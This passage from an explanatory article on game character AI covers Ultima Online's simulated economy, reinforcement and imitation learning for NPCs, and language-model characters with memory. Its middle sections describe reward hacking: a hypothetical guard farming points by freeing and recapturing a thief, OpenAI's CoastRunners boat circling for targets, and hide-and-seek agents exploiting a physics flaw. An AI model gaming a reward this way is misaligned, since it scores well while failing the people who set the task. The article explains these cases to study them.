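Koster has an interest in defending his own design, but there is older evidence for the hoarding. Simpson (1999), writing from inside Origin, the company that made the game, reports in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* that the designers kept adding resources to the store, and that these too piled up in players' possession. One character had more than ten thousand identical shirts in his house. The early economy was not a clean test, though, because players had also found a way to copy gold. Simpson quotes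 a designer who said this "destroyed the 'experiment'".

The creatures' decision-making failed for a separate reason, which was that every hungry animal had to search the area around it and then find a route to its food, and this took too much computing power. The team first made the searches less frequent, then put creatures to sleep whenever no player was nearby. Koster says the sleep rule alone ruined the large-scale ecology. Sleeping wolves didn't hunt rabbits, so a shortage of food in one place could no longer push predators into another.

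Origin had programmed the shopkeepers to make a profit, but this failed too. They sold raw materials cheaply to help beginners practise a craft, then bought back the finished goods at a higher price. They soon had heaps of unwanted goods and no money. When a shopkeeper refused to buy more shirts, many players reported it as a bug. The designers tried giving shopkeepers blue armour to sell, but players who made armour complained of unfair competition. The designers eventually dropped the profit goal, and the shopkeepers paid with gold that the game created from nothing.

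### What the remedies cost

Ownership and crime rules are the most direct way to deal with thefts like that of the loaf. The game records who owns each object and treats taking it without permission as theft, whether a player or an NPC does it. But if designers rule out theft completely, a starving shopkeeper will stand beside a full bread stall and do nothing, which is hard to believe. Enforcement can also look silly, as when Nesmith's guard chased the deer.

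An object's data can also specify who may use it. In a comment below his article, Koster notes that *The Sims*, a game about running a household, reversed the usual search by having objects broadcast what they offer to characters nearby. This also takes less computation. If 50 characters each check 200 objects, the game makes 10,000 checks, but if each object reaches only four characters, it sends 800 messages. A designer could have the loaf offer "eat" to its owner and "buy" to everyone else, so that no one has the option to steal it. But characters can't improvise actions that objects don't offer, so if the cart in the lane offers only "push", no guard will climb over it.

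Designers can make important characters unkillable so that quests remain possible to finish. Players on Hacker News recall that killing the wrong character in *Morrowind* could make the main story impossible to complete, and that its successor, *Oblivion*, prevented this. Their recollection is weaker evidence than a developer's account. One drawback of the method is that when a shopkeeper gets up after taking a spear in the chest, the player learns that the character matters to the plot and that the attack has no lasting effect. Another is that NPCs that can't die can spread disease indefinitely, as they did in the Corrupted Blood outbreak. Nesmith describes a different solution in *Skyrim*, where a relative can take over a dead character's role or quest. This lets the death have consequences, but the studio has to provide an heir for each important character.

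Simulating distant characters in less detail saves computing power and can prevent deaths the player never sees. *UO's resource system, part 3* (Koster, 2006) proposes that the game stop running individual wolves and rabbits when no player is around. It would periodically calculate how many of each should remain and recreate them when a player approached. For the market town, the game could subtract a day's bread from the stalls without simulating each purchase, and nobody would die over bread while the player was away. However, this method loses personal history. A count of rabbits does not record which one has survived ten hunts, and a player who returns to town may find that nothing in particular has happened to anyone.

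Developers can also limit how far an effect spreads. A working check on location would have kept Corrupted Blood in its dungeon. When *Ultima Online*'s shopkeepers began paying for unwanted shirts, they bought only about ten an hour, so that players could not earn endless gold by automating the sales. In the market town, a designer might let only two guards respond to a shout, or cap the number of times two characters can reply to each other. Such limits are safe but can look arbitrary to a player who sees a guard one street away ignore a murder.

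The last resort is a reset, which puts the world back into a known state. *Ultima Online* adopted a continuous version by creating new resources at a roughly constant rate, no matter how many shirts players hoarded. The sheep came back, but killing them no longer changed the world for long. A reset also fixes only what it covers, so restarting Blizzard's servers could not end the plague while saved pets still carried it.

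### When an accident is worth keeping

Many players love these accidents. In the discussion of the dying cats, one wrote that unexpected interactions were "just the way I like my bugs". GamesBeat's critic wanted Bethesda to let players turn the original Radiant AI settings back on, because the released world felt too convenient. Nesmith thinks, "with or without evidence" as he admits, that Radiant AI was deeper in *Skyrim* than in *Oblivion* but that players noticed it less because it ran more smoothly. If he is right, studios have less incentive to improve such a system, because they get less credit for it as it gets better.

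However, the stories that circulate years later are mostly the funny ones, because a player who quits a game over a missing merchant has much less to tell. Simpson reports that *Ultima Online*'s players complained loudly when the creatures stopped appearing, and even GamesBeat's critic suspects that most players hate it when things break.

The best guide is whether the player can undo the loss. A forum manager in the cat discussion found the drunken brawls funny but said he could do without the "cat massacre". Unlike a brawl, which ends by itself, a cat's death is permanent. In a single-player game, the player can load an earlier save, but that helps little if the shopkeeper died ten hours ago and the player has only just noticed. In a shared world, the studio cannot rewind events for one person without affecting everyone else.

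Players also need to see why a character acts. Koster argues that a hungry dragon is more interesting than a randomly placed one only if players can tell the difference. If they know the dragon is hungry, they can herd deer towards it instead of fighting it.

How much freedom characters can have also depends on what players expect from the game. *Dwarf Fortress* has no story to finish, so the collapse of a colony can be a satisfying end. A role-playing game with a written plot must give players a way to reach the ending. In the market town, the designer could safely let the shopkeeper steal the loaf, flee and spend a night in jail. Before letting the guard kill the shopkeeper, the designer would need to leave the map where the player could still find it, and give the baker a line about the fight.

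## Training a character by reward or by example

The guards and shopkeepers described so far make choices that somebody wrote down as transitions, scores, costs or needs. Developers can instead leave the choices to a training program. In reinforcement learning, they write a rule that scores results, and the program searches for behaviour that scores well. In imitation learning, they record people playing, and the program trains the character to act as those people did. Both methods produce a policy, like the trained network that steered one of the earlier guards round the cart.

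### How a score becomes behaviour

At each step, the game gives the guard's network a list of numbers, such as the guard's position, the thief's position and speed, and the distance to the nearest wall. The network returns a probability for each action, perhaps 0.5 for running left round the overturned cart, 0.3 for running right and 0.2 for waiting. The program picks an action at random using those probabilities. The game then advances one step, and the scoring rule assigns a reward, which is usually zero.

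Training is meant to increase the total *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

The guard earns the point for an arrest long after the turn that made it possible, so the program needs a way to divide the credit among the guard's moves. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how many points the guard will go on to collect from any situation. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 points as the guard reaches the cart. The guard goes left, catches the thief and collects 1 point. That is 0.6 more than predicted, so the program makes going left from there slightly more likely. If the thief gets away, the result is 0.4 less than predicted, and the program makes going left slightly less likely.

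### One point per thief

Suppose the designer gives the guard 1 point for each thief it catches and nothing for anything else. The guard can also release prisoners, because the game needs it to free those who pay a fine. An evening in the market lasts 600 seconds, and the guard can recapture a thief within 20 seconds of opening the jail door. A guard that keeps freeing and recapturing the same thief therefore makes 30 arrests in an evening, while one that keeps thieves locked up soon runs out of people to catch.

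The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each release. The total then equals the number of thieves in custody at the end of the evening, so repeatedly catching and releasing a thief adds nothing to the score. DeepMind (2020) states that, in general, extra rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". Such a reward equals γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where Φ measures how good a state is, here by the number of thieves in custody. Ignoring the discount factor γ, the guard loses any reward it gained by reaching a better state when it returns to the old one.

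But the guard now scores highest when the town has the most thieves, so its best strategy is to hide behind the tannery until six people have stolen something. The designer therefore also subtracts 2 points for every theft.

| What the guard does all evening | Thefts | Catches | Releases | +1 per catch | also −1 per release | also −2 per theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches one thief over and over | 1 | 30 | 29 | **30** | 1 | −1 |
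| Hides, then jails six thieves | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | **6** | −6 |
| Watches the stall and jails the one person who steals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stands in front of the stall so that nobody can reach the bread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The designer wanted the behavior in the third row, but none of the three rules gives it the highest score. Adding a reward for each sale would get the guard out of the customers' way. Somebody would then have to work out what else a guard could do to raise sales. Scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers wanted is called *reward hacking*. Training may never produce it, but a designer can't count on that.

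### The boat and the box surfers

OpenAI ran into the problem with *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, so they trained a boat to maximise the score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers had used the game's own score as the reward rather than writing one for the experiment. That score works for people because they want to finish the race anyway.

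Extra rewards can also work well. OpenAI later trained a team, OpenAI Five, to play *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they rewarded intermediate events, such as collecting resources, as well as winning, and subtracted the other team's rewards. They chose these rewards once, based on their knowledge of the game, and found that this first choice worked fairly well.

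A sound reward isn't enough if the simulated world has flaws that a character can exploit. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes or ramps. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare.

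After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders had started locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

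The boat's designers wanted it to finish the race, but it scored well without doing so. The surfing seekers did what was intended and found the hiders, though they exploited a fault in the physics to do it. They discovered the fault during training as Bartle's explorers would, by trying things most players would not think to try. This tendency makes trained agents useful as automatic testers. It also means that a guard trained in an unfinished town will learn the town's bugs as well as its layout, and may stop working when somebody fixes them.

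Newer agents need much less practice. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained model that could reflect on each game and revise its approach. It reports that the agents developed similar tool use far faster. The comparison is loose because the set-up was simpler and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment.

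### Opponents outside the training

A trained character has practised against certain opponents, and players will not behave like them. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, playing 80 per cent of its games against its newest version and the rest against older ones. To add variety, Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes and the items the heroes bought. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

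The researchers did not take this as proof that the team could handle anything, so they let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so some won more than once. Those teams may have found a repeatable trick or may simply have been very good, but we can't tell which from the totals. The winning rate slightly overstates the software's strength, because the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the game properly began. Without those games, it lost about 1 per cent. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the public had four days to look for weaknesses, while players of a released game have years.

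The clearest later evidence comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, though it was poor at Go in general. It lured KataGo into a kind of blunder that strong human players could also learn to provoke. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tried three defences, including repeated training against such attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

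A town full of carts and ladders is unlikely to be easier to defend against exploits than Go, which has fixed rules and a small board. Varied training helps a character handle situations that players create by accident, but it helps less against a player who looks for a weakness and then posts it online. Such a weakness matters less in a market guard than in a champion. Some players will enjoy discovering that the guard never looks up, as long as the quest with the gate key still works.

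### Copying people

OpenAI's first suggestion after the *CoastRunners* boat was to learn from demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. In the simplest form of imitation, the program goes through recorded play moment by moment and adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to what the person did. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*(action | situation). If 80 of 100 players went left round the cart and 20 waited, the guard will go left roughly 80% of the time and wait the other 20%.

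The guard also copies the players' bad habits, and it learns nothing about situations the players avoided. Good players don't wedge themselves between the fountain and the cart, so the recordings don't show how to get out. One small mistake puts the guard in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a large modern agent trained by example and then by reward. It plays commercial games as a person would, using the picture on the screen, a mouse and 96 keyboard keys, with no access to the game's internal state. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and trained it mostly on recorded human play. In some sessions, one person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the recording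 linked each instruction to the actions that followed. The recordings didn't include the players' reasoning, so a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small set of good examples. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 per cent of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Pro model only 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players under the same time limits. In *Minecraft*, which it had not trained on, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. It lagged further behind people at gathering resources and at combat, a skill that a guard character needs. Hunting a deer in the Viking game *Valheim* requires creeping up from downwind and reacting within a fraction of a second if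 the animal bolts.

The training also reduced the model's general ability. Its scores fell by about 15 per cent on a mathematics test and nearly 20 per cent on a science test, relative to the original Gemini. The team calls the loss minor, and it would hardly matter in a companion that chops wood, but it might matter in one that players expect to give good advice.

The SIMA team also let the agent keep learning without human recordings. One Gemini model proposed tasks in *ASKA*, another game new to the agent, and a second watched video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent's average rose above 50, the threshold for success. This method avoids writing a scoring rule for every task, but it makes the second model's judgement the reward. The team checked that model's scoring against human preferences on a small set of recordings. An agent that practises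 for long enough could still find behaviour that looks like success on video without completing the task.

### From a fast driver to a fair one

Players rarely want the strongest possible opponent, a problem Sony's researchers faced with Gran Turismo Sophy, a driver trained by reinforcement learning for the *Gran Turismo* racing games. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) explains that the ordinary computer-controlled cars in *Gran Turismo 7* use hand-written rules to follow a line set by a human expert. Sophy had no line to follow, and *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that it learned without explicit human demonstrations and that experts steered its behaviour through the reward.

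Sophy, an AI racing driver, became fast before it learned to race fairly. Racing allows light contact, and human judges decide when a bump is unfair. In July 2021 Sophy was faster than any of its human opponents, but it lost its first series of races, largely because of penalties for dangerous driving. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward that accounted for sportsmanship as well as speed, and reports a win against four of the world's best drivers.

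The penalty for collisions was hard to set. According to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, the driver becomes timid if the penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low. The developers therefore also penalised situations where a judge would usually blame the driver, such as running into the car in front.

The size of the penalty can determine whether the guard chases the thief at all. Suppose a chase through the crowd ends in an arrest 60 per cent of the time and knocks somebody over 20 per cent of the time. With 1 point for the arrest and a penalty of 2 for the bystander, a chase is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the guard runs. With a penalty of 5, it is worth 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the guard does better to stand still, which scores 0. Early in training, the guard knocks over far more people, so even a moderate penalty can teach it to give up chasing before it has learned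 to do it well.

A penalty only discourages an action, as with the shopkeeper's stolen bread. To forbid an action, the game can set its probability to zero before the program picks one. For example, it could prevent a guard from striking anyone who hasn't drawn a weapon, whatever the network computes. But this blocks only individual actions, not their results, so a guard that may not strike can still walk towards somebody until they back off the edge of the quay.

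A studio also needs to adjust the character's skill. It can save copies of the network during training and use the early ones for beginners, though these may make silly mistakes, such as running into walls. It can also slow the character's reactions or limit its speed, preferably during training so that the network learns to act sensibly within those limits.

Sophy has since moved from the laboratory into the game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that version 2.1 races against people in selected custom races, and that the game's developers still supply the tracks, cars, physics and race rules.

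### Learned legs and written tactics

*ARC Raiders*, an online shooter that Embark Studios released in October 2025, uses training more narrowly, to make its larger enemies walk. These are robots with several legs. Explosions push them around and players can shoot their legs off, so a fixed walking animation wouldn't work. Martin Singh-Blom, who leads Embark's machine-learning research, says in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* that the team found no other method that worked for legs. The flying drones use ordinary control methods.

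Everything above leg control is hand-written, using behaviour trees and utility scores. If a box lies in the way, the tree sends the robot forward, and the learned part determines whether it climbs over the box or walks round it. In PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*, the game's design director, Virgil Watkins, says the learning is "literally only for teaching them to walk and navigate the environment". Singh-Blom agrees in his own interview, although the programme entry for *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026) makes the broader claim that the robots learned to "fight with intent".

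Even getting legged robots to walk took a team of five to ten people several years, and Embark nearly cut the system more than once because the movement looked poor. A technique called adversarial motion priors improved the movement enough to save the system. A second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from sample animations, and the robot earns reward when the network classifies its movements as samples. This combines training by reward, which gets the robot to its destination, with training by example, which makes its walk look right.

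A robot that has lost several legs may be unable to walk, which would end the fight early. ConsolePCGaming's *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid*, drawing on another outlet's report of Singh-Blom's talk, describes small pushes that the robot can give itself in violation of the laws of physics. These pushes lower its reward, so the robot uses them only when it has few alternatives.

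The robots still surprise Embark's staff, who once saw a leaper, a fast jumping robot, inside a dome they had not known it could enter. They never found out how it got there. Singh-Blom remarks that one-in-a-million events happen all the time when a game has millions of players.

The robots are not trained while people play, though many players came to believe that the robots were studying them. Developers watch players' clips and then improve the robots by hand or with more training. In one example from PlayCentral's *ARC Raiders*, a leaper could not follow a player into a tunnel, and the team then worked on how well the robots perceive their surroundings.

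In *Black & White*, which Lionhead Studios released in 2001, the player was a god with a giant animal that learned from how it was treated. The animal could eat, throw or befriend almost anything it found, and the player stroked it to encourage an action or slapped it to discourage one. The game recorded these lessons and built small decision trees from them, using the property that best separated what had earned strokes from what had earned slaps. An animal slapped for eating a villager and stroked for eating grain might conclude that it should leave all living things alone, when the player had meant only people. The player could correct this by praising it for eating a fish. Lionhead limited the risk by writing the animal's needs and actions by hand, so that it learned mainly which ones to use, on what and when. A creature that misbehaved also affected only the player who had taught it,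 whereas a guard in a shared town that learned from everybody would also learn from the players Bartle called killers.

### Changing one habit

If players complain that the guard chases children, the designer could fix a behaviour tree by adding a condition. A neural network has no single part that controls how the guard treats children, because each of its numbers affects many decisions.

A simple policy for a guard might have only three numbers. It adds 0.7 if a person is running, 0.4 if they are carrying goods and 0.4 if they are close to a stall, and the guard gives chase if the sum is above 1. A child who runs past the stall with empty hands scores 1.1. If the designer lowers the number for running to 0.5, the child scores 0.9 and the guard no longer gives chase. But a thief running away from the stall with a loaf also drops from 1.1 to 0.9, so the guard ignores the thief too. The designer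 can try lowering the number for stalls instead, because there are only three numbers and each is labelled. OpenAI Five had about 159 million numbers, none of them labelled.

Baker and colleagues found signs of this entanglement when they gave their hide-and-seek agents new tasks. The agents had spent millions of games building shelters, yet they learned to build one around a post slightly more slowly than agents that started from nothing. The researchers think this is probably because the skills had become entangled and hard to adjust separately, but they did not test this explanation directly.

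Developers therefore change the conditions and train again. When Embark's team wants more of some behaviour, it builds practice scenes that encourage it and varies where the objects are, so that the result doesn't depend on one layout. Retraining can also alter behaviour that was already acceptable, so testers have to recheck the old behaviour too. Game updates create the same work. *Dota 2* changed so often that Berner and colleagues developed what they call surgery, a set of tools for fitting an old network to a new version of the game without losing its skill. They used it more than twenty times in ten months. The team switched to a new version only eight days before the match against OG, and training from scratch would have taken months.

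Language models may make it easier to request a particular behaviour. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a model turned written instructions into reward functions. The system was asked for one driver that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible, and human viewers judged that it produced both. It still needed a person's involvement to get consistent results, and each request required training a driver.

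To keep the guard from chasing children in the market, a designer would do better to leave the network unchanged and divide the work as *ARC Raiders* does. A hand-written condition that excludes children determines whether the guard has anyone to chase, and the network takes over only once he has started to run.

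## Giving a character a language model, a persona and a memory

Hand-written rules and a trained policy don't give the shopkeeper anything new to say when players ask about the weather, the thief, the north road or whether yesterday's bread was stale. A language model can answer all these questions, but its answers may be wrong for this particular stall even if they would be true of most.

### One turn of dialogue

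The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each time the player speaks, the game has to send a prompt with everything about the town that the shopkeeper should know. A short one might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Persona | You keep a stall in the market square. You are thrifty, dry and fond of gossip. You have never left the town. |
| World state | It is morning. On the stall: 6 loaves at 2 coins, 4 ropes at 8 coins, 5 flasks of lamp oil at 3 coins. |
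| Retrieved memory | Yesterday this customer bought a rope for 8 coins. |
| Recent conversation | The customer greeted you and asked whether the north road is safe. |
| Rules | Sell only what is on the stall. You may lower a price by up to a tenth. Never give goods away. Answer in one or two sentences. |
| New input | The customer wants three ropes and two flasks of oil, and asks what they cost. |

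The model might generate a reply that gives the total as thirty coins and warns about the north road. The game shows the reply, adds it to the recent conversation and waits for the player to speak again. A writer creates the persona and the rules, which form the persona prompt and stay the same from turn to turn. The game fills in the rest of the model's input.

The game has to keep the information it supplies up to date. *Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants built a weapon merchant. The organisers supplied a worldview, persona, role, knowledge and state, with about 20 weapons per conversation, and kept all of it fixed during each conversation. In a running game, a fixed stock list would be wrong as soon as the player bought an item.

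The meaning of a short answer also depends on what came before it. "That sounds good" may express interest in a rope or accept a price. *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides a sale into stages, such as showing goods, offering a price and asking for confirmation. The model must name the stage of the previous turn before it chooses the next stage. A follow-up, *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reports that this design raised compliance with the main safeguards from 78.1 to 99.6 per cent. Another language model played the customer in the 300 test dialogues, and human customers may be less orderly.

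### Three failures at the stall

Suppose the player asks for a lantern, which the stall doesn't sell. The stall does sell lamp oil, and shops that sell oil usually sell lanterns, so the model may well offer one for twelve coins. The rule about selling only what is on the stall makes this hallucination less likely but doesn't prevent it. In their first paper, Kim and colleagues gave the merchant two lists, one of every item in the game and one of its own stock. They told the model to use the full list in casual conversation and the stock list during a sale, so the merchant could talk about lanterns without offering any. It referred to the right items more than 95 per cent of the time. It could still be wrong nearly one time in twenty, so the game must check the stock itself before completing a sale.

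A character can also draw on knowledge from outside its world, because the model learned from text about the real one. The shopkeeper may suggest a plastic bag to keep the bread fresh. One of the characters in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because he shared his name with the eighteenth-century economist. A persona which says that the character has never left town discourages such answers, but the model still has the knowledge. Designers can at least avoid famous names. The shopkeeper may also name the thief if the prompt includes the whole quest log, so the game should leave out anything this character mustn't reveal.

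The third failure is a contradiction, such as a shopkeeper charging 8 coins for a rope yesterday and asking for 10 today. If the prompt contains no price, the model makes up a plausible one each time, and even with the right prices it may add up an order wrongly. In the second paper by Kim and colleagues, the model playing the merchant writes a placeholder where the total belongs. The game calculates the total from the listed items, inserts it and keeps the finished line in the conversation history, so that later turns refer to the right figure. The share of correct totals rose from 84.3 to 99.3 per cent. The placeholder covers only the first offer, so the model generates the numbers again once haggling begins.

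The program can look up the list price of rope in the game's data. But if the shopkeeper promises a player a discount on their next rope, the program has to save that promise and find it later.

### The memory stream

The historical model for such a memory is the town of Smallville, which Park and colleagues filled with 25 characters in the style of *The Sims*. The characters ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each had a memory stream, a dated list of sentences about what it had seen, heard and done, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The whole list was too long for a prompt and could distract the model, so the program scored every memory against the current situation and used the best:

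score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency was 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rated each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). For relevance, the program turned the memory and the situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. It then rescaled each measure so that the lowest value among the memories became 0 and the highest 1. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ were all 1.

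Suppose the player returns and asks what rope cost last time, and the shopkeeper has three memories:

| Memory | Hours ago | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled recency | Rescaled importance | Rescaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard chased a thief past the stall | 2 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 | **2.05** |
| This player bought a rope for 8 coins | 24 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
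| I swept the stall | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The chase ranks first, although the player asked about rope. If the prompt had room for only one memory, the shopkeeper would have to guess the price. This is partly because of the rescaling. The recency values were close before rescaling, at 0.89 for the sale and 0.99 for the chase, but the sale is the oldest of the three memories, so its value drops to 0. If the shopkeeper also had a memory of sweeping the stall 200 hours ago, the sale's rescaled recency would be 0.83 and it would rank first, with a total score of 2.16 against 2.09 for the chase. Doubling the weight on relevance would also put the sale first. A real prompt has room for many memories, which makes such misses rarer, but after a few months in the market the shopkeeper would have thousands of memories to choose from.

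Retrieving observations doesn't give a character an understanding of the people it meets. When researchers asked Klaus, a student in Smallville, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he ran into most often but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gave the model the character's latest 100 memories and prompted it for three questions that those memories could answer. The program then retrieved memories relevant to each question, prompted the model for conclusions, and stored these as new memories with references to the evidence. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. In the market, the model might conclude from several sales of rope and oil that a player is preparing to explore a cave,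 and the program would store that conclusion even if it were wrong.

The last component was planning. Without it, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch was plausible at each of those times. The model sketched the day in five to eight parts, broke these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revised the plan when an event called for a reaction.

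### What Smallville got right and wrong

Park and colleagues tested the design by having 100 people watch replays of characters' lives and rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. They converted the rankings into ratings, so that two versions with equal ratings would each be ranked above the other about half the time. The complete design scored 29.9. Without reflection it scored 26.9, and without reflection or planning it scored 25.6. Answers that online workers wrote in the characters' voices scored 23.0, and a version with no access to its memories scored 21.2. The workers weren't professional writers, so the study doesn't show that the characters would beat a studio's writing staff. The raters also judged written answers rather than playing a game with the characters.

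In a separate run of two game days, one character, Isabella, began by intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three had other commitments, and four expressed interest but made no plan to go.

These errors resemble those in the market stall example. Rajiv said he had not been following the local election, although he had heard about a candidate. Tom knew what he wanted to discuss at the party but was unsure whether there was a party, because the program had retrieved his memory of the plan but not of the party. Characters rarely invented whole events, but they embellished real ones. Isabella, for example, added that the candidate would make an announcement the next day.

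Other errors came from gaps in what the characters knew about places. Some went into shops after closing time. Some entered an occupied one-person bathroom because the model took "dorm bathroom" to mean a shared one. Park and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the description of each place.

The characters were also too agreeable, perhaps because models are trained to follow instructions. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she eventually said she was very interested in literature. A shopkeeper with this weakness would soon agree with whatever customers said about its prices.

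### Memory after Smallville

Most memories of this kind still use this scoring rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). Some designs add other ways to search. *GATSim* (2025), a traffic simulation, also matches keywords, places and times. A keyword search for "rope" would have found the memory of the sale, which scored lower than the memory of the chase. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) stores a character's conversations separately from its knowledge of the world, so that a guard and a shopkeeper can share one model, with their memories swapped in and out.

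A memory the program retrieves can still mislead. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that a remembered statement may record an intention, a mistaken belief or an event that the player later corrected. Suppose the player offers 7 coins for the next rope and the shopkeeper changes the subject. A week later, the stored conversation contains a rope and a price of 7 coins, and the model may treat the offer as a deal.

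*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether personal assistants could tell proposals a user had accepted from ones the user had never acknowledged. Access to old conversations didn't reliably help them do this. With one model, switching off the search of those conversations improved one measure of this ability and slightly worsened another.

In an example from Xu's *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (2026), a character collected three herbs, gave one away and now holds two. A model that reads these as separate facts may subtract the gift again and conclude that one herb is left. Xu's character ran on a laptop, where rereading its whole history after every change would take too long, so the program kept the model's stored calculations for unchanged memories and replaced only those for revised ones. The model got the number of herbs right in three repetitions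 when the program processed the replacements as the newest text, but subtracted the gift a second time when the program put them in the old memories' positions. The test used one invented character and updates that Xu had scripted.

The game already tracks the shopkeeper's stock and can avoid this problem by putting the correct number in the prompt. It can also record completed sales itself and leave the model's memory for opinions, rumours and offers, each labelled as such.

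### How common these parts are

*Generative Agents* is only one of the 42 studies that Mian and colleagues analysed. They searched three academic databases for work published between January 2022 and February 2026. Two reviewers independently screened 377 records by title and abstract, which left 50 studies. They then scored each study out of 5 on questions such as whether it described its model clearly and tested its characters, and dropped the eight that scored below 3. From the rest they recorded 36 facts per study, including which parts each system had:

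| Component | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World state in the prompt | 29 | 69% |
| Rules or limits on output | 29 | 69% |
| Short-term memory (recent conversation) | 25 | 60% |
| Planning | 23 | 55% |
| Emotion or personality model | 20 | 48% |
| Store of background knowledge | 18 | 43% |
| Reflection | 16 | 38% |
| Long-term memory | 13 | 31% |
| Calls to tools or game functions | 7 | 17% |
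| Retrieval-augmented generation | 6 | 14% |
| Safety filter | 2 | 5% |

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of texts and adds the best matches to the prompt. Mian and colleagues call short-term memory and world state "near-universal", which overstates their shares of 60 and 69 per cent. The figures also don't describe games on sale. Of the 42 studies, 22 concern agents in simulations or research versions of *Minecraft* rather than characters that players talk to, and such an agent may have no conversation to remember.

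Mian and colleagues conclude that none of the systems they reviewed stays coherent over repeated sessions. The prompt fills up, summaries drop details, and eventually the character contradicts itself. They suspect that memory has replaced dialogue writing as the main obstacle to believable characters. Their search ended in February 2026, but Xu's later work doesn't overturn the conclusion, since it covers eight rounds of updates to one character. Nobody in this literature has shown a shopkeeper character staying consistent with a player who visits every evening for months.

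### Whether tighter prompts help

The usual way to control a character is to write a persona into its prompt, which 37 of the 42 studies did. When the character misbehaves, the obvious response is to add more instructions.

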